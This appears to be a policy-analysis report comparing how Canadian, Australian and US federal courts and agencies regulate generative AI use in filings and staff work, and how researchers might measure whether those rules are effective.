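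Little seems to have changed by the autumn. In October 2025, Crampton, who was about to retire, said that very few lawyers had declared AI use and warned that the court "won't hesitate" to impose higher costs (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). No count for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, and the court did not take part in the survey of Canadian courts published in June in *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* (Mach, 2026). Breaches continue. Canadian Lawyer describes a 2026 decision in which Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found two non-existent cases in a self-represented litigant's argument, concluded that AI must have produced them, and pointed to the duty to declare.

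### Announcing a rule and having it followed

It would be easy to conclude that disclosure failed at the Federal Court. In fact hardly anyone disclosed, so the court learned very little about disclosure. What the court tested was the announcement of a disclosure rule, which is a different thing:

effect of announcing = compliance rate × effect of disclosing + any other effect of the announcement

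Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the 980 AI-assisted filings contained a fabricated citation, and that a declaration always led someone to find it. Under full compliance, declarations would have led to the discovery of 98 bad filings. With four declarations, the expected number is 0.4. The disclosure duty would have looked useless because so few people complied, even though it worked perfectly when they did.

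Dividing the measured effect of the announcement by the compliance rate would give an unreliable estimate of the effect of disclosure, because dividing by 0.004 multiplies any error in the measured effect by 250. The method also requires the last term of the equation to be zero, which is unlikely here.

The notice could have had effects even if nobody declared using AI, though nobody has measured them. Its warning about invented cases and its references to reliable sources, such as the free Canadian law database CanLII, may have led some readers to check their citations more carefully. Others may have stopped using AI, or reworded its output to hide it. The notice also gave judges like Fothergill and Ring a specific duty they could cite.

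National counts of fabricated citations can't show whether the Federal Court's disclosure rule has had an effect. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts seven Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026, and argues that no institutional response has slowed the rise. The count begins on January 1, 2024, twelve days after the court's first notice, so it includes no period before the rule. It also covers 45 courts and tribunals, many of which never required disclosure.

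It is still unclear what full compliance would achieve, and the benefit would probably shrink as AI use spreads. If 3.5% of filings carried a declaration, a judge or opponent who checked only those would review one filing in 29. If half of filings carried one, checking only those would save just half the work. Crampton mentioned that when speakers at conferences ask who is using AI, more than half the room raise their hands.

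### Why so few people declared

Crampton thought people might not be using AI, might not know about the notice, or might be deliberately ignoring it. The show of hands makes the first explanation unlikely for lawyers, though some of those who raised their hands may use AI only for work that needs no declaration.

Ignorance of the duty is a good explanation for why self-represented litigants rarely declare AI use, since many of them go to court only once. The Federal Court's web page on AI, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mostly about what judges and their clerks may do, and only one sentence directs litigants to the notice and the video. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for lawyers. The legal press had covered the notice, the videos and the first sanctions by October 2025, but declarations were still rare.

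Lawyers may also fear that declaring AI use will draw suspicion. Before the first notice, the Canadian Bar Association had warned that courts would treat filings that disclosed AI use more harshly. The court's promise about adverse inferences only partly addresses that worry, because it does not bind the other side. Crampton said the declaration was meant to let opponents "maybe pay more attention" to citations and evidence, and Diner hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. A lawyer who declares AI use therefore invites the opponent to examine the document closely, and the court can't promise otherwise because that is the declaration's purpose.

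*How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) nevertheless recommends that other courts combine a disclosure duty with such a promise, so that litigants are not deterred from disclosing. The Federal Court has done both since May 2024, but few litigants have disclosed AI use.

Some people may also fail to declare AI use because the notice's scope is unclear to them. Diner said that using legal research software needs no declaration, but that asking generative AI for the leading cases does. A product like Visto.ai, which is sold for research but can invent cases, could seem to fit either category. This uncertainty may excuse some people who declare nothing, but not those who paste a chatbot's paragraphs into their argument, because the notice plainly covers them.

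The lack of a penalty probably mattered too, although adding one had no obvious effect in its first four months. In *Hussein*, *Choi* and Ring's case, the judges discovered the AI use through invented authorities. A lawyer who uses AI and checks every citation is very unlikely to be discovered, so in practice the penalty just adds to the punishment for fabricated citations and gives careful users little reason to declare. Some of them may also agree with Sookman, who, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no convincing reason for a declaration once a person has properly verified the content.

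Lawyers probably don't declare AI use because doing so brings some trouble and no benefit, while staying silent has almost no consequences. People without lawyers probably don't declare it because they have never heard of the duty. The court could test these explanations by adding a compulsory yes-or-no question about AI to its filing form, much as Nebraska's federal court makes everyone certify one way or the other. If ignorance was the main cause, declarations would rise sharply. If people were avoiding scrutiny, many would answer "no", and a detector run on a sample of filings would find far more AI text than the answers suggested.

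### What other Canadian courts chose

Most Canadian courts and tribunals have no rule on AI use. Of the 249 that Macintosh Zheng looked at in July 2026, 167 had no policy, 19 required disclosure and 6 prohibited some use of AI. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, bars evidence that AI created or altered. None of the prohibitions covers legal research.

In the largest group of policies, courts tell filers to be careful and to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person must verify what AI produces. Alberta's three courts jointly issued such a notice in October 2023, and courts in Quebec, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador used similar wording. Nobody can see who complies with these notices, as with New York's Part 161. The Federal Court's rule therefore looks worse than Alberta's partly because its failure is visible.

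British Columbia's Provincial Court requires people to disclose AI use when a judge asks. Anyone who is asked therefore knows about the duty, and anyone who refuses to answer risks costs, dismissal or contempt. But the duty applies only if a judge thinks to ask. If judges asked in a random sample of cases instead of only the suspicious ones, the court would also get a rough estimate of AI use, though its accuracy would depend on how honestly people answered.

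Ontario adopted an idea that the Canadian Bar Association had called unnecessary. Since December 1, 2024, its civil rules have required every factum (a party's written argument) to include a certificate that the authorities cited are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI. This requirement has the advantages of the universal certificate that Rodriguez and Grossman suggested to the Fifth Circuit, and it casts no suspicion on the signer.

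But even if most people complied, they might not have checked their cases. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) argues that people who do not know that AI invents cases will sign in good faith. By March 2026, he had found 111 decisions with fictitious cases, 87 of which involved self-represented litigants. Courts could print a warning next to the signature, with instructions for checking a case.

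The certificate also does not cover invented quotations. Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases* describes an Ontario hearing in 2026 that stopped while everyone looked for words that a factum attributed to a real Court of Appeal decision. In another Ontario case, a party quoted a passage from a Supreme Court of Canada judgment that contains nothing like it. Someone could truthfully certify that both decisions are authentic. The Tenth Circuit's new rule in the United States also covers quotations.

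It is unknown whether Ontario's certificate reduces fabricated cases. Canadian decisions on fabricated cases rose from seven to 80 in the year after it took effect, but that rise alone doesn't show that the certificate failed. A fair test would compare audited filings from Ontario with those from provinces that only issued warnings.

A recent audit shows how to do part of that work. Macintosh Zheng's company, Courtready, compared the case names in nearly 2,500 of the Federal Court's own decisions with the reference codes printed beside them, then had people read the mismatches. Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reports that 38 decisions, or about 1.5%, contained a wrong code. Macintosh Zheng presented these as innocent errors, and Diner, now chief justice, said the court would correct them. The same check on factums from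 Ontario and Alberta would find many invented cases, along with ordinary mistakes like these.

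## Australia: restrictions in New South Wales, guidance in Victoria

The supreme courts of New South Wales and Victoria, Australia's two most populous states, took different approaches to AI. Victoria's court issued guidelines in May 2024 that mostly advised caution. In New South Wales, practice note SC Gen 23, in force since February 3, 2025, prohibits the use of generative AI in witnesses' written evidence. Comparing the two states could show whether restrictions achieve more than advice, but researchers' current counts of fabricated citations are probably inadequate for that comparison.

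### The two texts

The table compares *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (Supreme Court of NSW, 2025) with *Guidelines for Litigants* (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2024). An affidavit is a witness's sworn written statement, and submissions are a party's written arguments.

| | New South Wales | Victoria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Affidavits and witness statements | No AI to generate or rephrase the content, and each document must state that AI did not generate it | "Particular caution", and the final text should reflect the witness's own knowledge and words |
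| Expert reports | No AI drafting without the court's permission; with it, the expert identifies the parts AI helped with and normally attaches the prompts | The same caution, plus the existing code for expert witnesses |
| Written submissions | AI allowed, but the author must state in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant | AI allowed, and whoever signs is responsible for accuracy |
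| Confidential material | Suppressed, subpoenaed and similar material stays out of AI tools, unless the tool is closed, does not train on the material and uses it only for that case | A warning that the information may not be secure |
| Disclosure of AI use | No general duty | Opponents should ordinarily tell each other, and the court where appropriate |

SC Gen 23 is much stricter on evidence, but it allows lawyers to use AI to draft submissions, prepare chronologies and summarise documents. The note also exempts spelling and grammar checkers, translation, ordinary search engines and legal research software that uses AI to search.

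Neilson (2024) reported in *'Not a substitute': Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban* that the ban, where it applies, would cover closed systems as well as public chatbots, and that lawyers who broke it could face contempt proceedings and lose the evidence. Chief Justice Andrew Bell wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession.

Suppose a lawyer pastes a witness's rambling email into ChatGPT, asks for a clear statement in date order, and has the witness read and sign the result. This breaks the New South Wales rule against using AI to rephrase a witness's evidence, even if every fact is right. In Victoria the witness only had to ensure that the statement reflected their own knowledge and words, so it is arguable whether a tidied version complied. A spelling check is fine in both states, but a chatbot asked to fix the grammar will often rewrite whole sentences,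 so people can break the New South Wales rule by accident.

Victoria asked for more disclosure but set no penalty. It also encouraged self-represented litigants to name any AI tool they had used, and promised that judges would still consider their documents on the merits. Canada's Federal Court made a similar promise, but few people there disclosed anything.

Every affidavit in New South Wales must include the compulsory statement, so researchers could count how many comply, as they could with Nebraska's certificates. The statement about citations is less useful to them because only people who used AI for their submissions have to make it.

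### Later rules in other courts

Since 2025, Australian courts have converged most on checking. Under the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Accuracy of References in Submissions* (2025), written submissions must end with the name of the individual responsible for them, not just the name of a law firm. By giving their name, lawyers tell the court that they have verified every reference, whether or not anyone used AI. A barrister who argues the case in court also becomes responsible for the written submissions. Lawyers who cite non-existent cases risk referral to their regulator and may have to pay costs personally.

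In Queensland, people without lawyers need only "endeavour" to cite accurately, and the direction lists free websites where they can check their citations. Hearsay (2025), a Queensland barristers' journal, contrasts this with New South Wales, where non-lawyers who use AI have the same obligations as lawyers.

On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) replaced its guidelines with a practice note that covers checking in more detail. People who use AI should confirm that their sources exist, support the point and contain the words quoted. They may not use one AI tool to confirm another's output, but they may read an original source stored inside an AI tool. New South Wales forbids only checks done entirely with AI. Such checks can fail. In *Mata*, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it invented was real, and it had answered yes.

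Most courts now expect people to disclose AI use when asked. Victoria's new note drops the expectation that opponents ordinarily tell each other about their AI use. Instead, people must be ready to identify the AI-written parts of a document and explain how they checked them. South Australia and Western Australia take broadly the same approach, according to *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz.

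The Federal Court of Australia requires more for evidence. *Australian Courts Grapple With Generative AI In Court Proceedings* (Egan, 2025) described the court's position in April 2025 as still to "watch and wait". A year later the court issued its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026). Witnesses who relied on an AI summary or analysis must now disclose this at the start of the document. They must also disclose AI-made images and recordings, and any other use of AI that might affect whether the court admits the evidence or how it uses it. The court plans to use these disclosures when it reviews the note. Canada's experience suggests that it should first check how many people comply.

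The courts still differ most on witnesses' own evidence:

| Court | AI help with the wording of an affidavit |
|---|---|
| New South Wales | Forbidden |
| Western Australia | The affidavit must be in the witness's own words |
| Federal Court | Allowed, with disclosure in some cases |
| Victoria | Allowed, with "particular caution" |
| South Australia | Allowed, but rarely appropriate for character references |

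Queensland's direction covers only submissions. Under the Supreme Court of Western Australia's *Guidelines for the use of generative AI*, AI content "must not substitute the witness's own voice", wording that is close to the New South Wales ban. But Western Australia does not require a statement in every affidavit, and it leaves experts to consider whether to disclose AI use. In South Australia, experts may use AI only where its use is reasonably apparent and they can establish its reliability, according to Williams and colleagues. The South Australian guidelines took effect in six courts on January 1, 2026 (Supreme Court of South Australia, *Supreme Court issues guidelines for the use of generative AI*, 2026).

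Some of the agreement comes from an October 2025 report by the Victorian Law Reform Commission. Victoria's 2026 note takes its guiding principles from the report, and the Federal Court also cites it. Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI in Court proceedings* (2026) says the County Court's note also draws on the commission's work. Tasmania issued guidelines in October 2026. *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers who ignore them may face disciplinary proceedings or personal costs orders.

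New South Wales may also change its position. In *Use of Generative AI*, Bell (2025) invited lawyers to comment on SC Gen 23 for a review. In June 2026, the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession still marked the note as under review in *Artificial Intelligence*, its list of Australian court rules. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule*, Bell has defended the note's "more cautious approach" as deliberate but accepts that better technology may address some of the concerns behind it.

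### Comparing the two sides of the border

New South Wales and Victoria share a uniform law on the legal profession, which also applies in Western Australia. In a speech to the Australian Bar Association, Bell (2025) recalled doing many cases in other states and finding that barristers there shared "common professional values".

The dates also make the two states easier to compare. Victoria's guidelines stayed in force unchanged until May 14, 2026, so for more than 15 months after SC Gen 23 began, only New South Wales had new restrictions. The best "before" period is the six months or so between Victoria's guidelines and November 21, 2024. New South Wales published the first version of its note that day, and lawyers may have started to change their habits as soon as they read it.

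Such a comparison would measure restrictions against advice that many Victorian lawyers had apparently not read. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* cites a survey by the state's legal regulator, in which only 29.1% of lawyers had read the court guidelines. The commission's *Promoting awareness and education to support safe use of AI* dates that figure to April 2025, almost a year after the Supreme Court issued its guidelines. Many lawyers never go to court, so the share among those who do was probably higher. Without a similar figure for New South Wales, researchers could not tell whether a difference between the states came from New South Wales's stricter rules or from more lawyers having read them.

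National law firms make it hard to separate the two groups. Williams and colleagues advise lawyers across Australia not to use AI to "draft, embellish, alter or rephrase a witness's evidence". This advice is very close to the New South Wales ban, which no other court in their comparison has fully adopted. The Law Society of Western Australia's *Court information* points out that differing rules make compliance harder for lawyers who work across borders, so a firm has good reason to use one strict policy everywhere.

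Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reworded 10% of affidavits in both states before the ban, and that the ban cut this to 4% in New South Wales. If half of Victoria's affidavits come from firms that follow the New South Wales rule everywhere, Victoria's share would fall to 7%. Difference-in-differences would then put the ban's effect at 3 percentage points instead of 6. Researchers could reduce this error by studying small firms that practise in only one state.

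SC Gen 23 also introduced several requirements on the same day: the ban on AI in affidavits, the compulsory statement, the permission for experts, the citation checks and the limits on confidential material. Amendments to the state's civil procedure rules took effect that day too (Supreme Court of NSW, 2025). Researchers can separate some of these effects because the clauses cover different documents. For example, a change in affidavits is unlikely to come from the duty to verify citations in submissions. But they cannot separate the effects of the ban from those of the compulsory statement, since both apply to every affidavit.

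News of AI errors in court also reaches lawyers in both states. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that Rishi Nathwani, a senior barrister, had apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for fake quotations and non-existent judgments in a murder case. If the news alarmed Victorian lawyers more than those in New South Wales, Victoria's filings would improve more, and the New South Wales restrictions would look less effective than they are.

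Courts within a state did not all adopt AI rules at the same time. For example, the Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted SC Gen 23 only from January 12, 2026, so a study needs a separate start date for each court's rule.

### What the Australian counts can show

*GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, has the most useful count by state. It identifies 87 Australian cases from January 2023 to September 30, 2025 in which the official record mentions suspected or confirmed use of AI in a party's material. Self-represented litigants accounted for 68 of them and lawyers for 10. New South Wales and Victoria together had 47, apparently 26 and 21 respectively.

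New South Wales has about 8.6 million people and Victoria about 7.1 million, so each state had roughly three recorded cases per million. The cases are too few to show whether the ban made a difference, since chance alone could hide a large gap. The 95% interval for the New South Wales rate relative to Victoria's runs from about 40% lower to about 80% higher.

The figures also combine the periods before and after the ban. The researchers break the cases down by year only for the whole country, where about 5% were decided in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 75% in the first nine months of 2025. If New South Wales followed that pattern, it had only six or seven recorded cases before 2025, far too few for a baseline.

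The state totals also include federal cases, because the UNSW researchers grouped cases by where the court heard them. Neither state's rule applies in a federal court. In one federal case, a native title claim in Victoria, the Federal Court of Australia ordered the applicant's solicitors to pay costs over false citations generated by AI. Four of the five cases involving lawyers that the researchers describe in detail came from federal courts. Removing the federal cases would leave even fewer to compare.

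The count includes fabricated citations as well as AI-assisted documents that were incoherent, badly argued or far too long. The researchers warn that formal guidance may itself lead judges to mention AI more often.

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession gives only a national caseload figure, 1,226,085 cases finalised by Australian courts in 2023–24. AI misuse cases in 2025 arrived at a rate of about 87 a year, or about 7 for every 100,000 finalised cases. The rate for courts alone is lower, because the 87 include cases from tribunals and commissions and the caseload does not. The true rate of misuse is presumably much higher, since many Australian courts publish only selected decisions and the public often cannot see the filings. Comparing the states would require each court's caseload and a count of its AI misuse cases by date.

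### Measuring what each clause protects

Even a perfect count of fabricated citations would be little help in judging whether the ban on AI in affidavits works. Fabricated citations mostly appear in submissions, where SC Gen 23 allows AI. Affidavits seldom cite cases because witnesses use them to describe what they saw and did. The ban could therefore fully protect witnesses' own words without changing the number of fabricated citations. If that number fell, the duty to verify citations would be a more likely cause than the ban.

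Each clause needs its own outcome:

| Clause | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Affidavits and witness statements | Share of cross-examined witnesses who disown, or cannot explain, something important in their own statement |
| Compulsory statement about AI | Share of affidavits that include it |
| Expert reports | Share of cross-examined experts who cannot explain how they reached a conclusion |
| Written submissions | Share of sampled citations and quotations that are false |
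| Confidential material | Share of firms whose AI tools meet the note's conditions |

Studying affidavits with an AI detector would measure only compliance with the ban. Lawyers drafted affidavits for witnesses long before ChatGPT. If the ban merely returns that work to lawyers, it will remove AI wording from affidavits without better protecting the witnesses' own words. Cross-examination tests whether witnesses stand by what they signed, whoever wrote it.

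A study could take random samples of trial transcripts from both states. It should group witnesses by the date they signed their statements, because a trial in 2026 may rely on an affidavit from 2024. The people judging the answers should not know which state or period each transcript came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of witnesses disown something important, and that the ban cuts this to 8% in New South Wales while Victoria stays at 12%. The study would need about 1,900 witnesses in each state and period, or some 7,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of reading, but more practical than waiting for enough recorded cases of fabricated citations.

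Most cases settle before trial, so these witnesses are not typical. Barristers in New South Wales may also ask about AI more often because every affidavit now mentions it, and more questions would expose more problems. As a check, researchers could compare affidavits with what the same witnesses wrote before any lawyer was involved, such as emails or incident reports, and count the important facts added, dropped or made stronger.

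The ban may also harm self-represented litigants who write poor English, because they are allowed to use AI to translate an affidavit but not to rephrase it. A study should also compare how often courts in each state reject these litigants' affidavits as incomprehensible.

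## US federal agencies: rules for staff and for applicants

Federal agencies write AI-use rules for their own staff and for outsiders who send them applications or legal filings. The two sets of rules can differ sharply within one department. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has made ChatGPT available to all its staff, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds medical research, rejects grant applications written largely by AI. The Justice Department's immigration courts let lawyers use AI for their filings but forbid court staff from using unauthorized AI services on government equipment.

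### What the budget office fixes

Rules for staff start with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). On April 3, 2025, it sent the main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. Its main aim is to get agencies to use more AI. In the White House (2025) announcement, the federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". A rise in AI use would therefore count as a success under M-25-21 but a failure under Judge Newman's ban in Ohio.

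The text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an unofficial copy, sets deadlines counted from that day in April.

| Deadline | What agencies have to do | What each agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 | Name a chief AI officer | Whom to appoint |
| September 30, 2025 | Publish a compliance plan | How to comply |
| December 29, 2025 | Write a policy on generative AI ("should", not "must") | Which tools staff may use, and with what data |
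| April 3, 2026 | Apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it | Which uses are high-impact, and whether to waive a safeguard |

AI counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review. Small, short pilots are exempt.

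A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It applies to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. That December, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires new contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It also gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to provide staff with a way to report outputs that violate those principles. M-26-04 expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The White House list of memoranda, whose latest entry is from June 24, 2026, shows no replacement for any of the three.

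### Four agencies and their chatbots

OMB left the choice of chatbots to the agencies, which had already been making that choice for two years. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?* collected their rules around the end of 2023. Agriculture had prohibited generative AI for official work, the Social Security Administration had blocked it on agency devices, and Justice had no separate rule. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that existing federal policy, for example on data privacy, could hinder their use of generative AI.

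The table follows four agencies from that period to their later rules.

| Agency | Around 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Public chatbots blocked on its network | Its own chatbot for every employee by September 2025 |
| Homeland Security | Some commercial chatbots allowed, with public information only | Commercial chatbots barred in June 2025 in favour of government ones |
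| Interior | No non-public data in unauthorized AI systems | Public chatbots allowed for non-sensitive data in February 2026 |
| HHS | No tool excluded across the department | ChatGPT available to everyone |

GSA, which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government, changed the most. A letter of June 9, 2023, obtained by Federal News Network, ordered the block. By September 30, 2025, GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) described a chatbot, USAi, that every employee could use to draft documents or write code. GSA (2026) updated its AI directive on March 11, 2026, the day agencies' new purchasing policies were due under M-26-04.

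The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, barred commercial chatbots for work. Six months earlier, Boyce (2024), in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, had announced an in-house chatbot, DHSChat, for about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Coast Guard members had to cancel their commercial subscriptions, but they all got DHSChat (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). They may enter personal and law-enforcement data there, which they could not do in ChatGPT. It would therefore be wrong to record June 2025 as the start of an AI ban at the Coast Guard.

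A block can also have exceptions. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, blocks ChatGPT by default, but its acting director used it under a temporary exception, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception*.

Interior is the most relaxed of the four about public tools. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) lets staff use personal accounts as long as they enter nothing sensitive. Official content that AI generated or significantly influenced, including papers for internal deliberation, should name the tool and the date. The policy states no penalty, and the experience of Canada's Federal Court suggests that compliance could be very low.

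The Interior Department could measure AI use better than a court can, because it could compare usage logs from the chatbots it licenses with the documents staff produced, instead of relying on an AI detector. More of those logs may now survive, since the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how records law applies to AI inputs and outputs. The logs would still not show AI use through personal accounts.

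Some of Interior's advice on accuracy is doubtful. The department suggests asking a chatbot for its references to detect invented material, but in *Mata* ChatGPT responded that a case it had made up was real. The department's other suggestion, to check answers against independent sources, is much better.

HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes the department's generative AI policy as still in development on September 30, 2025. Staff may get a chatbot before or after their agency issues a policy, so a study of how chatbots affect their work needs the date they got access.

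### What a count of AI uses measures

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers uses in development, on trial, in operation or retired since the previous inventory. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt, as is most AI used for basic or applied research. For twenty common uses, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarizing reports, an agency only has to certify that they exist.

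The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a 70% increase, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* says the total more than doubled. The 70% figure is right if the 2024 total was 2,133, as PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* reports. For the total to have more than doubled, the 2024 total would have to be 1,805 or less, so ExecutiveGov probably relied on an earlier, incomplete count.

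Even the 70% figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from changes in reporting, not from any major change in what NASA did. Without NASA, the increase is 51%. About 9% of the listed uses were already retired, so a tool that failed and was abandoned still counts toward that year's total.

Even if every agency reported perfectly, the count would be a poor measure of benefit or harm. For example, one agency might list 50 tools that each save 20 employees an hour a week, while another lists a single chatbot that saves 10,000 employees an hour a week. The first agency would have 50 times as many entries but save a tenth as much time. If one of its tools also wrongly rejected 500 benefit claims a year, that tool would still count as one entry.

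OMB's form has a field for "expected benefits" but none for what the AI achieved. The impact assessments that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI may contain better evidence, because they must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. The inventory records only whether an agency has completed an assessment.

High-impact uses are the entries most likely to affect the public. Government Executive (2026) counted 445, of which 215 were at Veterans Affairs, including a tool that summarizes clinical data. But the count depends on how agencies apply the label. FedScoop found that some agencies removed the label from certain uses around the April 2026 deadline to apply safeguards to high-impact uses or stop them. The agencies may have corrected mistakes after a closer look, or they may have wanted to avoid the safeguards.

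Another 110 uses fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that test "extremely narrow", and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. Friedler's test would cover far more systems, including some that only sort paperwork. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a use is not high-impact, so outsiders can check the reasoning.

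### The NIH's two limits on applicants

NIH (2025) adopted two limits for grant applications due on or after September 25, 2025. It will not consider an application if the whole or any section is "substantially developed by AI." It also accepts at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, counting resubmissions and renewals but not training or conference grants.

The notice offers little data. It says that AI had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which would take one person almost seven years under the cap of six a year. It calls the share of researchers who averaged more than six a year "relatively low", but does not give that share or say how many applications the cap would remove.

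The limit on AI writing is hard to enforce. Researchers may use AI for "limited aspects" of an application, but the notice does not define "substantially" or require applicants to disclose AI use or provide a certificate. NIH says it will rely on detection technology. If it detects AI after an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation and suspend or end the grant.

A detector's result alone is weak evidence for penalties that heavy. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, AI largely wrote 2,500 of 50,000 applications, and a detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,500 applications correctly and 475 wrongly, so almost a quarter of the flags would be mistakes. NIH would need other evidence, such as drafts or an interview with the researcher, before it acted.

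NIH can enforce its six-application cap without an AI detector, because it can count applications in its own records. But the cap applies however the applications were written, so it blocks a researcher's seventh application even if all seven were written without AI, and allows six written by AI. This hardly matters if the aim is to protect reviewers' time, since a seventh application takes as long to review whoever wrote it. If the aim is to get original ideas, the cap helps only to the extent that people who submit many applications have fewer good ideas.

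### Immigration courts and local orders

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR) runs the immigration courts and their appeals board. In policy memorandum PM 25-40 of August 8, 2025, EOIR (2025) neither banned AI in filings nor required anyone to disclose its use. The Department of Justice still listed the memorandum in early 2026.

PM 25-40 relies mostly on duties that lawyers already have. A lawyer who files invented material has likely broken the rules of professional conduct, and may face discipline for knowingly or recklessly offering false evidence. Judges who suspect misuse should report it to EOIR's lawyer-discipline program and, where appropriate, its anti-fraud program. People without lawyers get little more than advice to check their citations.

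Individual judges and whole courts may add their own orders on using or disclosing AI, but EOIR's management must approve each one, so they have less freedom than federal trial judges. The appeals board can also make rules with the director's approval, or set guidelines in a published decision. The office within EOIR that hears cases against employers had already set guidelines in a January 2025 decision, and these override the memorandum in that office if the two conflict.

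This arrangement could help researchers. EOIR posts approved orders on its website, which would spare them the errors in privately run trackers. Refused requests would be even more useful, if EOIR kept a record of them. Judges whose requests were refused are probably about as strict as those whose requests were approved, so comparing their cases would remove much of the difference in temperament that complicates studies of federal judges. But there will be little to compare if management approves only mild orders or if hardly any judges request an order.

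The memorandum cites media reports as evidence of the problem and gives no figures on fabricated citations in EOIR's own courts. Reports to the discipline program will not provide reliable figures, because the memorandum encourages judges to make them and so may raise their number. Researchers would have to check a sample of filings from before and after August 2025.

EOIR also expected the Justice Department to issue department-wide guidance on generative AI by the end of 2025. EOIR wrote that OMB memo M-25-21 was "requiring" such a policy, although OMB had written "should". If other agencies read the memo the same way, the recommendation may have had much the same effect as an order.

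### When a rule reaches everyone at once

A difference-in-differences study needs a comparison group that the rule does not cover, and M-25-21 leaves almost none. Congress's audit office, the Federal Election Commission and government laboratories run by contractors fall outside it, but their work is too unusual to compare with that of, say, Veterans Affairs. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact safeguards, but they also do not publish the AI inventories a comparison would need.

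Comparing agencies with their own past is not much better, because other things changed too. AI models improved greatly over the same months, and a 43-day government shutdown interrupted agencies' work in 2025. The earlier period also had rules, so the comparison would at most show the effect of a change in emphasis. M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the inventories and risk-based principles back to the first Trump administration.

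Differences in when staff got a tool are more promising. Headquarters employees at Homeland Security had DHSChat about six months before the whole Coast Guard did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that headquarters cut its average time to answer a letter from 10 days to 8 in those months, while the Coast Guard stayed at 12. The tool's estimated effect would be to save 2 days. The Coast Guard's time should then also fall once it has the tool. If it stays at 12 days, something else at headquarters may have caused the improvement.

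The check is imperfect here because Coast Guard members lost access to ChatGPT in the same week, and some already had two military chatbots. Randomly chosen offices would make a cleaner comparison than headquarters and the Coast Guard, and a state government running a pilot with its employees could choose offices this way.

A rule can also take effect for everyone on the same date but affect some much more than others. The April 2026 deadline meant a lot of work for Veterans Affairs, which has 215 high-impact uses of AI, and very little for NASA, which has one. Researchers could ask whether AI projects slowed more at agencies with more high-impact uses. They would have to account for agency size, because Wirtschafter found that large agencies were expanding their use of AI faster than small ones anyway.

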